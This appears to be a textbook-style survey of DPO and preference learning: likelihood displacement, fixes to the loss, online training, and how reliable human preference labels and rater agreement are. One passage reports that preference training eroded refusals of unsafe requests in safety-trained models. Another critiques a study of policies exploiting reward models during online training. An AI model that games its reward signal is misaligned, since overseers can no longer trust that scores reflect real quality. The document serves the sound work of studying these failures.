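Researchers have seen a related effect in real language models, where DPO training often lowers the probability of the chosen response. The loss still improves because the probability of the rejected response falls faster. The probability that both lose must go to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

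They demonstrated it in a very simple setting, where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After an initial round of fine-tuning, they trained the model with DPO on one prompt with one preference pair, and repeated this for ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In Gemma-2B, training on the same preference reduced "No" from 65% to 44% and raised "yes" and "Yeah". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probability of "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

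In all these cases the label was right, in that the model was supposed to say "No" or "Sure". Earlier studies had attributed the falling likelihood to limited model capacity, many training examples or long responses, or the initial fine-tuning. None of these can be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues found the effect with a single training example and one-token responses, and in models that had not had the initial fine-tuning.

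#### Why similar responses cause it

Their explanation lies in how a language model computes probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding. Every token $z$ has a vector of its own, $W_z$, and its score is the inner product of $W_z$ and $h$. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. To make "No" more likely relative to "Never", a gradient step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. But every token's score depends on $h$, so the step changes the score of any token $z$ in proportion to

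$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}} \rangle.$$

A simplified example shows how "Yes" can benefit. Suppose each token's vector is a single number on a scale from refusal to agreement, with "Never" at $-2$, "No" at $-1$ and "Yes" at $+1$. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $+1$, so the update moves towards agreement. A step of size one changes the score of "Never" by $-2$, "No" by $-1$ and "Yes" by $+1$. If the model started with 5% on "Never", 85% on "No" and 10% on "Yes", it now has about 1%, 53% and 46%. The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 17:1 to 46:1, as the label required, but the probability of "Yes" has more than quadrupled.

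The same thing can happen with real token vectors, which have many dimensions. When the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, subtracting one vector from the other cancels much of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of the chosen token.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that they call the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen response and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

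$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \|H_c\|^2.$$

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the likelihood of the chosen response. This was tested by training models separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the score range in UltraFeedback, a large dataset of preferences labelled by GPT-4. Ranking the groups by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by likelihood displacement. Training on pairs with low scores even raised the likelihood of the chosen responses. Simpler measures, such as the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the effect.

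#### Models trained to refuse

Razin and colleagues then looked for the effect in safety training. They used two models that had already been trained to refuse many unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model generated two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one response was a refusal, the researchers marked it as preferred. If both were of the same type, they used a separate reward model to choose between them.

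DPO training on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The developers wanted only to make the models refuse more often, so a competing goal of helpfulness does not explain the fall.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The label on such a pair records which refusal the reward model scored higher, but doesn't show whether the policy should refuse. Someone reading the dataset would see that most of the chosen responses are refusals and might expect training to make refusals more common. This is a problem for using preference data as a proxy for intent, because the trained policy can move away from what the developers wanted even if every label is defensible.

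Razin and colleagues trained the models separately on pairs where both responses refused and on pairs where both complied, and refusal rates fell in both cases. They link the drop more to how similar the two responses are than to what the chosen response says.

### When a falling likelihood is harmless

A fall in the likelihood of chosen responses does not by itself show that training has gone wrong. Rafailov and colleagues point out that it often follows from how developers prepare the reference policy. If they fine-tune it on the chosen responses first, those responses resemble samples from the reference policy, and their average log-ratio is approximately

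$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

This is a KL divergence with the two policies in the opposite order from the usual penalty. It is zero at the start of training, so the average log-ratio can only fall from its starting value as the policy changes, even if every change is an improvement. In the Reddit experiments, win rates first rose and then declined as this log-ratio fell, much as they did as the usual KL divergence grew.

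Tests on larger models support this. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and compared their answers with those of other leading models. Models that gave chosen responses a higher likelihood recalled facts better, but were not reliably more likely to win the comparisons. A slightly lower likelihood tended to produce more varied answers and better results on new prompts. With DPO and IPO, very large gaps in likelihood between chosen and rejected responses were associated with worse results after about 1,000 training steps. A reward model judged these comparisons, so the results depend on how well its scores match people's wishes.

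Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that the likelihood of chosen responses has fallen too far. One is a decline in the total probability of the ten most likely next tokens, which makes the output more random. The other is a fall in entropy among those ten tokens, which means the model is concentrating probability on fewer of them. While the likelihood of chosen responses is falling, rising entropy suggests that their tokens are still the most probable, but by a shrinking margin. If entropy starts to fall instead, other tokens may have become more probable. Both signs can be calculated from the model's probabilities, without asking a judge to compare complete answers.

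Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record. When many answers to a prompt would be acceptable, probability lost by the preferred response is more likely to go to another acceptable one. The refusal experiment differs because nearly all alternatives to a refusal are harmful.

### Changing the pairs or the loss

Developers can try to keep the likelihood of chosen responses up by adding a term to the loss that rewards the policy for reproducing them. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the fall in refusal rates, but removing pairs with high length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. They found similar results when they kept up to 15%, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. If most pairs in a dataset contain two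 similar responses, this filtering discards most of the data, and it would have cost less to collect more distinct pairs in the first place.

The extra term can also worsen performance in general conversation. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's conversations, with GPT-4 as judge, it lowered DPO's win rate from 71.1% to 66.5%.

#### Importance sampling

Nguyen and colleagues locate the problem in DPO's implicit KL penalty, which they argue works only near the reference policy. Let $\Delta$ be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. At the start of training $\Delta = 0$, and for small values DPO's loss is approximately

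$$-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta\Delta}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}.$$

The middle term pushes the gap wider, and the squared term pulls it back towards zero. If both responses are sampled from the current policy, the squared term has on average the same effect on training as a KL penalty, up to a constant factor. But the pairs in a fixed dataset come from the reference policy or some other model. As the policy moves away, the squared term still acts only on those old responses and can lower the probability of both, which shifts probability to responses outside the data. In a numerical test with four possible responses, the squared term and the true KL penalty pulled in almost the same direction when $\beta$ was large, but could pull in partly opposite directions when $\beta$ was small.

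Importance sampling is meant to correct for this by reweighting the old pairs to resemble samples from the current policy. Each response has a ratio, its current probability divided by its reference probability, and the pair's weight is the product of the two ratios. If both responses have become ten times less likely, the pair gets one hundredth of its original weight.

On Anthropic's conversations, reweighting raised the win rate from 71.1% to 74.0% with GPT-4 as judge, and from 81.8% to 84.6% with a trained reward model. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 was small, from 5.8% to 6.3%, and a rival method with a stronger penalty reached 6.9%. Reweighting also cannot supply labels for responses that are missing from the dataset, so it is better at slowing a policy before it leaves the data than at bringing it back. In the three-response example, a policy that already produces $y_3$ 99.8% of the time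 would give the two labelled pairs a weight of about 0.00001, and training would almost stop with the policy still at $y_3$.

#### A separate penalty for each pair

Lee and colleagues adjust $\beta$ for each preference pair by estimating whether a slightly smaller or larger value would separate the chosen response from the rejected one more clearly. The estimate takes little extra compute because it combines the outputs of the current policy and the reference policy, which DPO already computes. They lower $\beta$ for a pair if the separation improves steadily as $\beta$ decreases, and raise it if the separation improves steadily as $\beta$ increases.

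On AlpacaEval 2, this raised Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate from 40.3% with DPO to 46.4%, and Mistral 7B's from 26.8% to 35.6%. The gains were smaller on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, where Llama rose from 32.6% to 36.7% and Mistral from 16.3% to 17.2%. Lee and colleagues took the competing methods' scores from other papers, so small differences may come from how each team trained its models. One competitor, which updates the reference policy during training, had a higher win rate for Llama before the length correction (47.2% against 44.9%).

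These gains suggest that a single fixed $\beta$ wastes some of the information in the pairs. The method still applies its penalty only to the responses in each pair, so the null-space argument holds for it too.

### Fresh samples and explicit rewards

A more direct solution is to label the responses that the policy has started to write. In online training, the developer repeatedly samples new responses from the current policy, has a person or a model compare them, and trains on the new pairs. In the three-response example, a policy that drifted towards $y_3$ would soon produce it, and a single comparison of $y_3$ with $y_1$ would add a row to $Q$ that connects $y_3$ to the rest of the data. A change would then leave the loss the same only if it moved all three log-probabilities by an equal amount, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to one.

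Early comparisons of online and offline training, including the one by Tang and colleagues, favoured online data. Rafailov and colleagues cite several studies, including Tajwar and colleagues (2024), in which online data proved critical to better performance. Tang and colleagues' results did not support the idea that this advantage comes from the fixed dataset's poor coverage, as a simple version of the null-space argument would imply. The weakening KL penalty that Nguyen and colleagues describe is another possible explanation, which they present as a hypothesis.

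Sampling from the model is also not enough by itself. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used pairs that each model had written just before training, and refusal rates still collapsed. They did not draw new samples during training, which might have revealed the growing number of harmful answers. But a model that usually refuses will usually produce two refusals, so new samples will often be the similar pairs that cause displacement.

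Online training also needs new labels throughout the run. Collecting them from people is too slow and expensive, so developers normally use a reward model or another language model as the judge. This brings back the proxy that direct methods had removed, and the policy may learn to exploit the proxy's errors.

A compromise is to train an explicit reward model and transfer its scores to the policy without reinforcement learning. Fisch and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If the reward model scores two responses at $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the policy's implicit rewards for them are $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$, training minimises

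$$\big[(r_1 - r_2) - (\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)\big]^2.$$

The target gap is now finite even when every rater preferred the same response, which removes DPO's incentive to widen the gap without limit. The reward model can also score pairs that no person has compared, so the developer can cover many more responses. But the loss still depends only on differences within pairs, so responses that appear in no pair remain undetermined. On the pairs that are covered, the policy inherits the reward model's errors about what raters prefer.

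### Does a cautious start help later?

Some developers combine the two approaches, using DPO on a fixed dataset first and then online training against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that the larger $\beta$ was in the DPO stage, the more the policy later exploited the reward model. One might expect the opposite, since a large $\beta$ should keep the policy close to text that the reward model can score reliably.

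In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$ (0.31, 1.0 and 2.38), then trained each version online against the average score of three smaller reward models. The online prompts were school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, where the share of correct answers measures true performance. To measure damage, they divided the reward-model score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the score ratio, and summed the positive differences over the run. The damage was 31.1 at the lowest $\beta$, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

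Sahoo and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of the mechanism. In the introduction, a diagram caption and the conclusion, they write that a high $\beta$ leads to responses outside the reward models' training distribution, but in the abstract and results they write that these responses are closer to it. Their measurements support the second account, since the responses' average distance from the centre of the training data fell from about 0.175 at the lowest $\beta$ to 0.163 at the highest.

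The other proposed link, that a high $\beta$ makes the policy less varied, is also weak. Entropy was almost the same in all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the version with the highest $\beta$ became slightly more varied during online training. The accompanying proof reaches the opposite result, that entropy does not fall as $\beta$ rises.

The main result has problems too. Normalised score minus normalised accuracy was negative for most of training, so accuracy was ahead of the reward-model score, whereas reward hacking would put it behind. At the lowest $\beta$ the difference reached about minus three million. Sahoo and colleagues divide by the starting accuracy plus roughly one ten-millionth, so a first evaluation with no correct answers would produce a number of that size. They also scaled the KL penalty in the online stage with $\beta$, so the three runs differed in both stages.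 Three results would also fall in increasing order by chance one time in six.

The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a high $\beta$ causes reward hacking. It also found that disagreement among the three reward models rose with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09, even as the responses moved closer to the centre of the training data. If repeated runs show the same pattern, then being close to the training data does not guarantee that a reward model can score a response reliably.

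## What a preference label measures

Over-optimisation and likelihood displacement can happen even when every label is correct. Human labels add a separate problem, because the answer a rater picks may not be the one they would want on reflection.

Suppose someone with chest pain asks a chatbot how to get rid of heartburn. One answer lists antacids and says heartburn is common and harmless. The other gives the same list but warns that chest pain can also be a sign of a heart attack and explains when to call an ambulance. An anxious person may well prefer the first because it is reassuring. But they asked because they want to be well, and if they knew what else the pain could mean, they would want the second.

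### What people ask for, prefer and value

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that developers could design an AI system to follow.

| Goal | What the system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It may take them too literally |
| Expressed intentions | What I intend it to do | My intention may be misinformed or harmful |
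| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows I prefer | I sometimes choose what is bad for me |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | Nobody can observe them directly, and they may still be harmful |
| Interest | What is objectively best for me | It may conflict with other people's claims |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

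In the heartburn example, both answers follow the instruction. The anxious person's momentary preference is for the first answer, but their intention, informed preference and interest all favour the second. Human intent, in the sense of what people want on reflection, is closest to informed preference.

A preference label resembles a revealed preference, but it is weaker evidence than most. Gabriel has in mind the choices people make in their own lives, whereas a rater compares two texts, often written in answer to somebody else's question, and does not have to live with the result. Gabriel points out that even real choices can mislead, because people choose things that harm them through ignorance or addiction, and those who have had few opportunities may learn to want little.

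A person's preferences can also conflict with each other. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Someone can genuinely want both reassurance now and good health later. A label records which answer the person chose on one occasion, but not which layer determined the choice.

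### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Alignment researchers often skip these distinctions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and judged that 79% did not define values and 82% used preferences in their place. These figures are rough. The researchers coded the papers themselves, and their average kappa was 0.22 on whether a paper defined values, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also drew their sample from papers citing four well-known works, most of them about training on human feedback, which probably raised the 82% figure.

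Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as fundamental. In decision theory, a preference is an ordering of two options. People order the options for reasons, such as wanting to be honest or kind, but the ordering does not include those reasons. Without them, a developer cannot tell how the same person would judge a new case. In the PRISM example about South Africa's president, each possible reason for the rater's choice could favour a different answer to the next question.

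They also argue that people cannot always put their values on one scale. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not consider the two equally good. If the options were equally good, a small improvement to one should settle the choice, but this person would probably still be torn if the risk of poverty fell slightly.

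A labelling task that requires a choice will produce an answer even when the labeller has no preference. If such answers split evenly, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two options equal scores, which implies that any small improvement to one option would make it the preferred one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explicitly extend their criticism of reward functions to DPO.

They suggest instead modelling a decision in three steps, in which a person judges the options by each relevant value, weighs those judgements against each other as far as the context allows, and then chooses. They would align a general-purpose assistant to agreed standards for what a good assistant does, rather than to the user's preferences.

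The best defence of preference data draws on concessions in the same paper. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work in narrow settings without sharp dilemmas, such as travel planning or maths homework, where people readily trade time against comfort or correctness against length. They also point out that raters in RLHF usually answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions, rather than reporting what they personally want, and a model can learn that standard from their choices. Comparisons are also much easier to collect than explicit accounts of people's values.

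On this view, a label can be useful without expressing anyone's deepest values, as long as the rater's choice depends on the standard and not on their mood or the wording of the question. Researchers can test whether this condition holds.

### Three assumptions behind a label

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that the usual treatment of labels assumes that the rater has a preference, that the labelling task captures it, and that combining the answers of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. The paper concentrates on the first two assumptions and describes three ways a response can fail to reflect a genuine preference.

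A rater may have no preference between two responses. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no real opinion a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions months later. Many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When later surveys offered "I don't know" as an option, the distribution of answers changed greatly. A rater who has to pick one of two responses similarly can't answer "I don't know".

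A second possibility is that the rater forms a preference while answering. Paul Slovic's work on constructed preferences, which he summarised in 1995, suggests that people often do this using whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose one option but rate another higher, so preference pairs that developers derive from ratings can differ from the choices the same people would make directly. Wording also affects their answers, and people respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate. Kanwal and Tran add that choosing can change a preference, because people often value an option more after picking it, especially if their initial preference was weak.

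The measurement can also fail when a rater misreads the task or clicks without reading. Ghafouri and colleagues call the result a measurement artefact.

A single label cannot distinguish these cases. In the notation of Ghafouri and colleagues, a rater's hidden preference $\theta$ about item $x$ is 0, 1 or empty, and the response $r(x,c)$ also depends on conditions $c$, such as the time, the wording and the order of the options. They propose asking the same thing under two sets of conditions and counting how often the answers match:

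$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x,c_1) = r(x,c_2)\big].$$

Here $X$ is the set of repeated items, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the two answers agree and zero otherwise. A rater who chooses at random between two responses has a consistency of about 0.5. Ghafouri and colleagues count two ratings on a 100-point scale as agreeing if the scores are close enough.

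### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Few preference datasets contain repeated questions, but Ghafouri and colleagues found some in PRISM, where people rated models' responses on a 100-point scale. They paired ratings that the same person had given for very similar prompts and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They report 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or about 20%.

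Some of those differences may be reasonable. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. When Ghafouri and colleagues further required both responses to come from the same model, 44 remained.

The paper also gives conflicting totals. An appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, rather than 683, and classes 54.9% of them as inconsistent. The main table's average difference of 23.7 points probably comes from the larger set, because if 80% of the 683 pairs differ by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by more than 58 points on average. The claim that the typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs probably comes from the larger set too. Since PRISM raters compared different models' answers to the same prompt, that set may include pairs of scores for different answers, and those scores ought to differ.

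The 44 identical cases are better evidence of instability. One person saw a model reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preferences, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive. In one of the artefacts, a response that only repeated the user's prompt received scores of 1 and 47.

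These categories depend heavily on the researchers' own reading. The researchers identify a non-attitude partly by the lack of any plausible reason to prefer one score over another, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 cases involving generic content, such as greetings, in that category. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved value-laden questions, and none of those was a non-attitude. PRISM therefore provides little direct evidence about the moral and political judgements that most concern Ghafouri and colleagues. The 44 cases also cannot be used to estimate how often people rate the same exchange inconsistently, because the researchers selected cases with scores at least 15 points apart.

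#### From scores to choices

A rater's scores can change while their preference stays the same. A rater who scores two answers 70 and 60 on Monday, then 40 and 30 on Tuesday, prefers the first answer both times, so direct methods such as DPO would get the same label on both days. The person who rated the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may also have used the scale differently each time.

Random shifts in a rater's scores are most likely to reverse a preference when two answers are close in quality. Suppose a rater scores the same answer on two occasions, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 15 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the error in the gap between two different answers' scores has the same standard deviation. The rater then puts the answers in the wrong order about 37% of the time when the true gap is 5 points, and about 2% of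 the time when it is 30 points.

This calculation supports the most important reply to Ghafouri and colleagues, which is that raters probably judge clear differences in quite consistent ways when the differences are in quality. The researchers largely accept this, and they also accept that a weak preference can be useful. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on that proportion, as long as the variation comes from considerations the model should learn and not from the order or wording of the options.

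### Different wordings in PluriHarms

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged the prompts in three of the pairs to be equivalent. In 16.7% of the 281 observations from these three pairs, the scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points.

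| Equivalent pair | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Whether collecting more ratings would help depends on the averages. In the security pair, many people gave the two wordings very different scores, but those differences mostly cancelled out, so the averages were almost the same. In the reactor pair, the first wording scored about 15 points higher on average, and more raters would only make the estimate of that difference more precise.

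The two reactor prompts may not have been equivalent. The first was a question about how to override boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms. The second was a request for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater gave the first 100 and the second 0. Both requests are dangerous, but a layperson might reasonably read the first as sabotage and the second as an attempt to improve performance. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to estimate how often wording affects harm ratings.

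In a follow-up survey of 15 people, roughly two (about 13%) gave equivalent prompts scores at least 15 points apart. They were rating prompts, so their scores do not show how wording affects a choice between two responses.

#### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. They conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, so their errors would not simply average out.

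However, "inconsistent" here refers to scores for different prompts on the same theme, not to repeated ratings of the same prompt, which the researchers did not collect. They grouped prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation expected in random groups of the same size from that person's own ratings. On this measure, a rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a score near 100 will look more consistent than one who gives a question about prevention 20 and a request for methods 90, although the second rater may have judged the prompts more carefully. The link between consistency and strictness may therefore come partly from how the researchers measured consistency.

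The 18.6% figure is also hard to trace. In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly sampled five raters for each prompt and compared the majority verdict with the one from all raters. Seventeen verdicts changed when they sampled only raters with low inconsistency, and eleven when they sampled only those with high inconsistency. Removing half the raters at random would probably change some verdicts on borderline prompts too, but the paper does not report that comparison. The researchers did not train a model on the filtered data, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering would improve one.

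### Checking labels before training

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which is evidence against the objection that the raters were careless. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in their PluriHarms measure, so developers could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

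Ghafouri and colleagues accept that statistical models can already allow for raters who differ in reliability, but argue that different problems with preference labels need different responses. Developers should exclude or downweight non-attitudes, improve the question when raters construct preferences from its wording, and repair the task when it produces artefacts. A single estimate of each rater's reliability would not show which response is needed.

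The simplest check is to repeat some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeats make up 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and that each person answer at least 15–20 repeats. For 10,000 labels at \$0.50 each, repeating 5% would add \$250 to a \$5,000 budget. A developer could also swap the order of the two responses in a preference pair and count how often the rater chooses the same one. More expensive checks include rewording some items, or asking the same people to rate 20–30% of the items again after one or two weeks.

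These checks can show that a rater's answers are unstable, but stable answers may still measure the wrong thing. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a repetition test even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive". A rater who misses the same factual error every time will pass too.

### Errors that raters do not notice

A rater can only penalise an error they notice. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that overall preference scores capture many types of error but give too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistencies. When shown responses generated to vary in assertiveness and complexity, people preferred the more assertive ones, and assertiveness also distorted their judgements when they marked errors. Asking raters to look specifically for mistakes may therefore help less than one would hope.

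The researchers also found preliminary evidence that RLHF may make models' responses disproportionately assertive. That result comes from training with a reward model, which can add its own biases, but a policy trained with DPO would also learn raters' preference for confident mistakes.

A simple calculation shows how strongly the result can depend on raters' ability to notice errors. Suppose a rater compares a cautious correct answer with a confident wrong one. They notice the error with probability $q$ and then always choose the correct answer. If they miss it, they choose the confident answer with probability $c$. The chance that the wrong answer wins is

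$$P(\text{wrong answer chosen}) = (1-q)\,c.$$

Raters who compare a correct answer with a confident wrong one may miss the error. If they notice it 30% of the time and otherwise choose the wrong answer 80% of the time, the wrong answer wins 56% of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives both answers the same probability, DPO's optimal policy is about 11 times as likely to give the wrong answer as the correct one. If raters notice the error 50% of the time, the wrong answer wins 40% of comparisons, and the optimal policy is about 58 times as likely to give the correct answer as the wrong one.

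More labels from the same kind of rater would not change either outcome. Developers would need raters who notice more errors, for example because they have more time, relevant expertise or access to sources. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest that systems inferring people's preferences should give more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation. This would bring labels closer to informed preferences, but extra time helps little when a rater lacks the knowledge to recognise a mistake.

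## How often annotators disagree, and what the disagreement means

Most preference pairs have a label from only one rater, so the dataset doesn't show which labels a second rater would have reversed. To measure agreement, researchers give some of the pairs to several raters and count how often they choose the same response.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Each labeller got 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool. Labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data. OpenAI's own researchers, who had set the criteria, agreed with each other only slightly more often, at 73%.

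*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for two other early datasets. One is for InstructGPT, which OpenAI used to extend RLHF to general instructions, and the other is Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses two newer datasets with several human labels per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares people with language models on Chinese questions.

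| Dataset | Who was compared | Agreement | Measure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Labellers with each other | 72% | Raw | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Reddit summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 | Raw | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Reddit summaries | Labellers with researchers | 77% ± 2 | Raw | Stiennon and colleagues |
| InstructGPT | Training labellers with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 | Raw | Wang and colleagues |
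| Anthropic conversations | Researchers with crowd workers | About 63% | Raw | Wang and colleagues |
| TaP | Three PhD students with each other | 77–80% | Raw | Jin and colleagues |
| MultiPref | Four annotators per pair | 0.268 | Weighted kappa | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five annotators per pair | 0.389 | Weighted kappa | Zhang and colleagues |

These numbers depend heavily on which pairs people compared. In the Reddit project, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The numbers also depend on how ties were treated. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, which probably removed many of the closest comparisons. MultiPref's annotators and TaP's students could declare a tie.

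Cleaning a dataset before release also hides disagreement. HelpSteer2's developers left the samples with the most disagreement out of the preference data they first published. Zhang and colleagues put them back, so their figure is based on the ratings before cleaning.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who choose at random between two responses will agree half of the time, so 73% is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

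$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

If raters pick each of two responses equally often, chance agreement ($p_e$) is 0.5, so raw agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46 and 63% gives 0.26. A tie option can lower chance agreement. If raters choose each response 40% of the time and a tie 20% of the time, $p_e$ is 0.36, and the same 73% gives a kappa of 0.58.

The figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are quadratically weighted kappas, which also take account of how far apart two answers are. Suppose raters answer on a five-step scale from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". Let $O_{ij}$ be the share of rater pairs who gave answers $i$ and $j$, and $E_{ij}$ the share one would expect by chance. Then

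$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}.$$

When two annotators strongly prefer opposite responses, their ratings are four steps apart, and the disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-step difference. A weighted kappa therefore cannot be converted into a raw percentage of agreement. Nor do the last two rows of the table show that people agreed less about MultiPref than about Anthropic's conversations. Still, 0.268 and 0.389 are both closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

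### If every disagreement were a mistake

It is tempting to turn an agreement figure into an error rate. Assume that every pair has one correct label and that each rater independently gets it wrong with probability $e$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$p = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2p - 1}}{2}.$$

With an agreement rate of $p = 0.73$, each rater errs about 16% of the time. The error rate would be 11% if agreement were 80%, and 25% if agreement were 63%. The 25% figure assumes that Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers were equally reliable. If the researchers never erred, the crowd workers would have been wrong 37% of the time.

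The calculation goes wrong when people want different things. Suppose no rater makes any mistakes, but on every pair 84% of people prefer one response and 16% prefer the other. Two randomly chosen raters will agree with probability $0.84^2 + 0.16^2$, which is again 73%. The equation is the same, except that the size of the minority replaces the error rate. Agreement would also be 73% if everyone preferred the same response on 46% of pairs and people split evenly on the other 54%. A developer cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether a 16% minority is mistaken or has different tastes, or even whether there is a consistent majority.

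A majority vote among annotators corrects mistakes when there is a right answer. When a minority has different tastes, the vote removes their preferences from the data, and when annotators are evenly split, it records a chance result as a preference.

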